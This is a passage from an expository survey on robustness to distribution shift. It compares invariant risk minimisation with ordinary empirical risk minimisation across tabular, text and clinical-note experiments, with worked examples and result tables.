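y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features and the noise has variance 1. The factor s equals 1 in training. Let V be the variance of b · r, and suppose that x and r are independent. With enough data, a regression on all the features then has a risk of 1 + (1 − s)²V in a new environment, compared with 1 + s²V for a regression on x alone. If s stays at 1, using all the features is better. If s changes to −1, the risks are 1 + 4V and 1 + V. They are equal at s = ½, so the relation between r and y has to lose half its strength before leaving r out pays off. The equation makes y depend directly on r, so the example really compares stable with unstable features,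 more than causal with non-causal ones.

Nastl and Hardt accept the causal theory and dispute only how often its assumptions hold. They suggest that their results may arise because each environment is a reweighted version of the others, with no weight equal to zero, so that the same classifier is best in all of them. This reasoning holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they also depend on the labels. In the two-bit model, weights that depend on both can turn an environment with b = 10% into one with b = 90%, which reverses the best use of the second bit.

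Their study is strong evidence for using all the features on tables like these, where the shifts were apparently too mild or of the wrong kind for selecting causal features to help. It cannot show that a predictor with all the features would stay accurate under a larger shift than the data contain. Nastl and Hardt point to two medical problems where earlier research suggests that causal methods do help, including predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

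### Choosing with a few labelled examples

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the success of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The training environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict poorly in the environment of interest.

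Their remedy is to collect a few labelled examples from the new environment. In their main example, doctors want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. They know that one group of symptoms will look different, but not whether a second group will. A predictor based only on the causes of the disease is safe, but one that also uses the second group of symptoms may be more accurate. The doctors can train both on the plentiful data from the original population, so they need the new examples only to choose between them.

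For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that if the candidates' risks differ by Δ, this takes a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably succeed with fewer. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require a number proportional to 1/Δ² in general, which for Δ = 0.01 is on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 100. Their more efficient procedure combines the candidates and rules out the worse ones in stages. They assume that there are enough training data to fit each candidate well and that the input distribution does not change too much.

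In the two-bit model, the losses of the ERM predictor and the invariant rule differ by 0.61 at b = 90%, so a handful of labelled examples should be enough to choose between them. At b = 30%, near the break-even point, the losses differ by only about 0.004, so choosing correctly would take hundreds of examples, but the wrong choice would do almost no harm.

### Shortcuts in text

The clearest recent success for IRM comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, researchers took three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They then created shortcuts in three ways:

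- With label-generated shortcuts, the label determines a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", which they inserted throughout the text.
- With confounding, a hidden variable influences both the label and the shortcut.
- With selection bias, they kept mostly texts in which some existing feature, such as length, matched the label.

The strength of each shortcut differed between the two training environments. For the label-generated words, for instance, the word matched the label 70% and 90% of the time. At test time, the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

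| Source of the shortcut | Reviews, ERM | Reviews, IRM | News, ERM | News, IRM | Plots, ERM | Plots, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 | 63.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, though its accuracy on data like the training data was 2 to 12 percentage points lower. But the researchers chose the penalty weight based on accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which amounts to DomainBed's oracle rule. IRM also did well on Colored MNIST only under that rule.

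Another reason to doubt the results for confounding is that they conflict with the experiments used to choose the penalty. In those experiments, ERM beat every version of IRM at every level of label noise on all three confounded tasks, although the accompanying text states that IRM always won. For the news articles with 20% label noise, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM scored 77.0% with the weight the researchers adopted, compared with 24.4% and 69.9% in the main results. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

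IRM's advantage also depends on label noise. On news articles with label-generated shortcuts, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% when the researchers added no noise. When they changed a quarter of the training labels at random, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. We would expect ERM's decline from the two-bit model, where a predictor gains little from using the second bit if the first is nearly always right.

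Another test used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession. The researchers took short biographies from the web and trained classifiers to tell apart ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, in which one is mostly male and the other mostly female. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing, compared with 8.4% for ERM. Because the researchers chose the strength of the correlation and reversed it completely in the test set, the results show how IRM performs under a severe shift, not how often such shifts occur.

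### When the source of the data predicts the label

A different 2026 test produced much smaller gains. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study what they call provenance shift, a change in the relation between a document's source and its label. For example, one hospital may contribute notes mainly from patients with a history of drug abuse. A classifier can learn to treat that hospital's abbreviations as evidence of drug abuse. It will then make errors when the hospital starts to contribute notes from all its patients.

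Their software extends DomainBed to text and creates shifts of any chosen size. In the main experiments, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and this ratio was reversed at test time. Both labels and both sources were equally common overall. A classifier that guessed the label from the source alone would therefore be right 80% of the time in training and 20% at test time. The scores are the accuracy in the worst group of test examples:

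| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Deaths in clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Repeating rare examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding common examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The simplest methods, which repeat or discard training examples until label and source are unrelated, were the most effective. They make the source less useful for predicting the label during training. They require knowing the source of every training document, and they are difficult to apply with many small sources because the rarest combination of source and label limits how much data remains.

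IRM may have gained so little because Tan and colleagues treat each source as an environment. A feature that identifies the source, such as a hospital's abbreviation, then occurs in only one environment, so IRM has no basis for rejecting it, as in the earlier example of countries with only one background each. The experiments with inserted words avoided this problem because every word occurred in both environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* cites a 2021 study of inference between sentences, in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known bias.

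The two tests also differ in how the researchers chose settings. Tan and colleagues chose them using validation data with the same link between source and label as the training data, which gives a method no credit for ignoring the source. Their comparison is closer to real use, where nobody has examples of the future shift.

Tan and colleagues also found that, across repeated runs of ERM, worst-group accuracy on data like the training data was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy after the reversal. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, accounting for 86% to 97% of the variance in the test scores on the three datasets. They therefore recommend testing a classifier on a series of artificial shifts before using it, to see how quickly its accuracy falls. The resulting curve applies only to the source that the tester varied.

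### Associations from pretraining

A pretrained language model may bring associations with it from earlier text, so a shortcut can have a meaning before the new training begins. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* includes one test of this kind. The researchers inserted the names of two well-known actors into film reviews, one mostly into positive reviews and the other mostly into negative ones. They then tested each classifier on the same reviews without a name, with a name that matched the label and with one that did not:

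| Method | No name (%) | Matching name (%) | Misleading name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

IRM greatly reduced the effect of the names but lost accuracy on the unaltered reviews. If a share m of the names is misleading, accuracy on reviews with names is 87.0 − 29.6m for ERM and 72.6 − 5.5m for IRM, so IRM is more accurate only if about 60% or more of the names are misleading. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM over all three conditions together (74.5% compared with 73.9%), but the names affected it more than with the larger weight.

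All these experiments used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The researchers kept it fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output, so that ERM and IRM would differ only in their objective. They left training the whole model to future work and warned that IRM may behave differently in networks with many more parameters.

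A tester can measure how much a larger model relies on names without retraining it, by swapping the names in a set of reviews and counting how many answers change. The ERM classifier's accuracy differed by 29.6 percentage points between matching and misleading names, so the swap must have changed at least 29.6% of its answers. The same calculation would work for a model of any size, but the share of changed answers must be measured separately for each model and feature.
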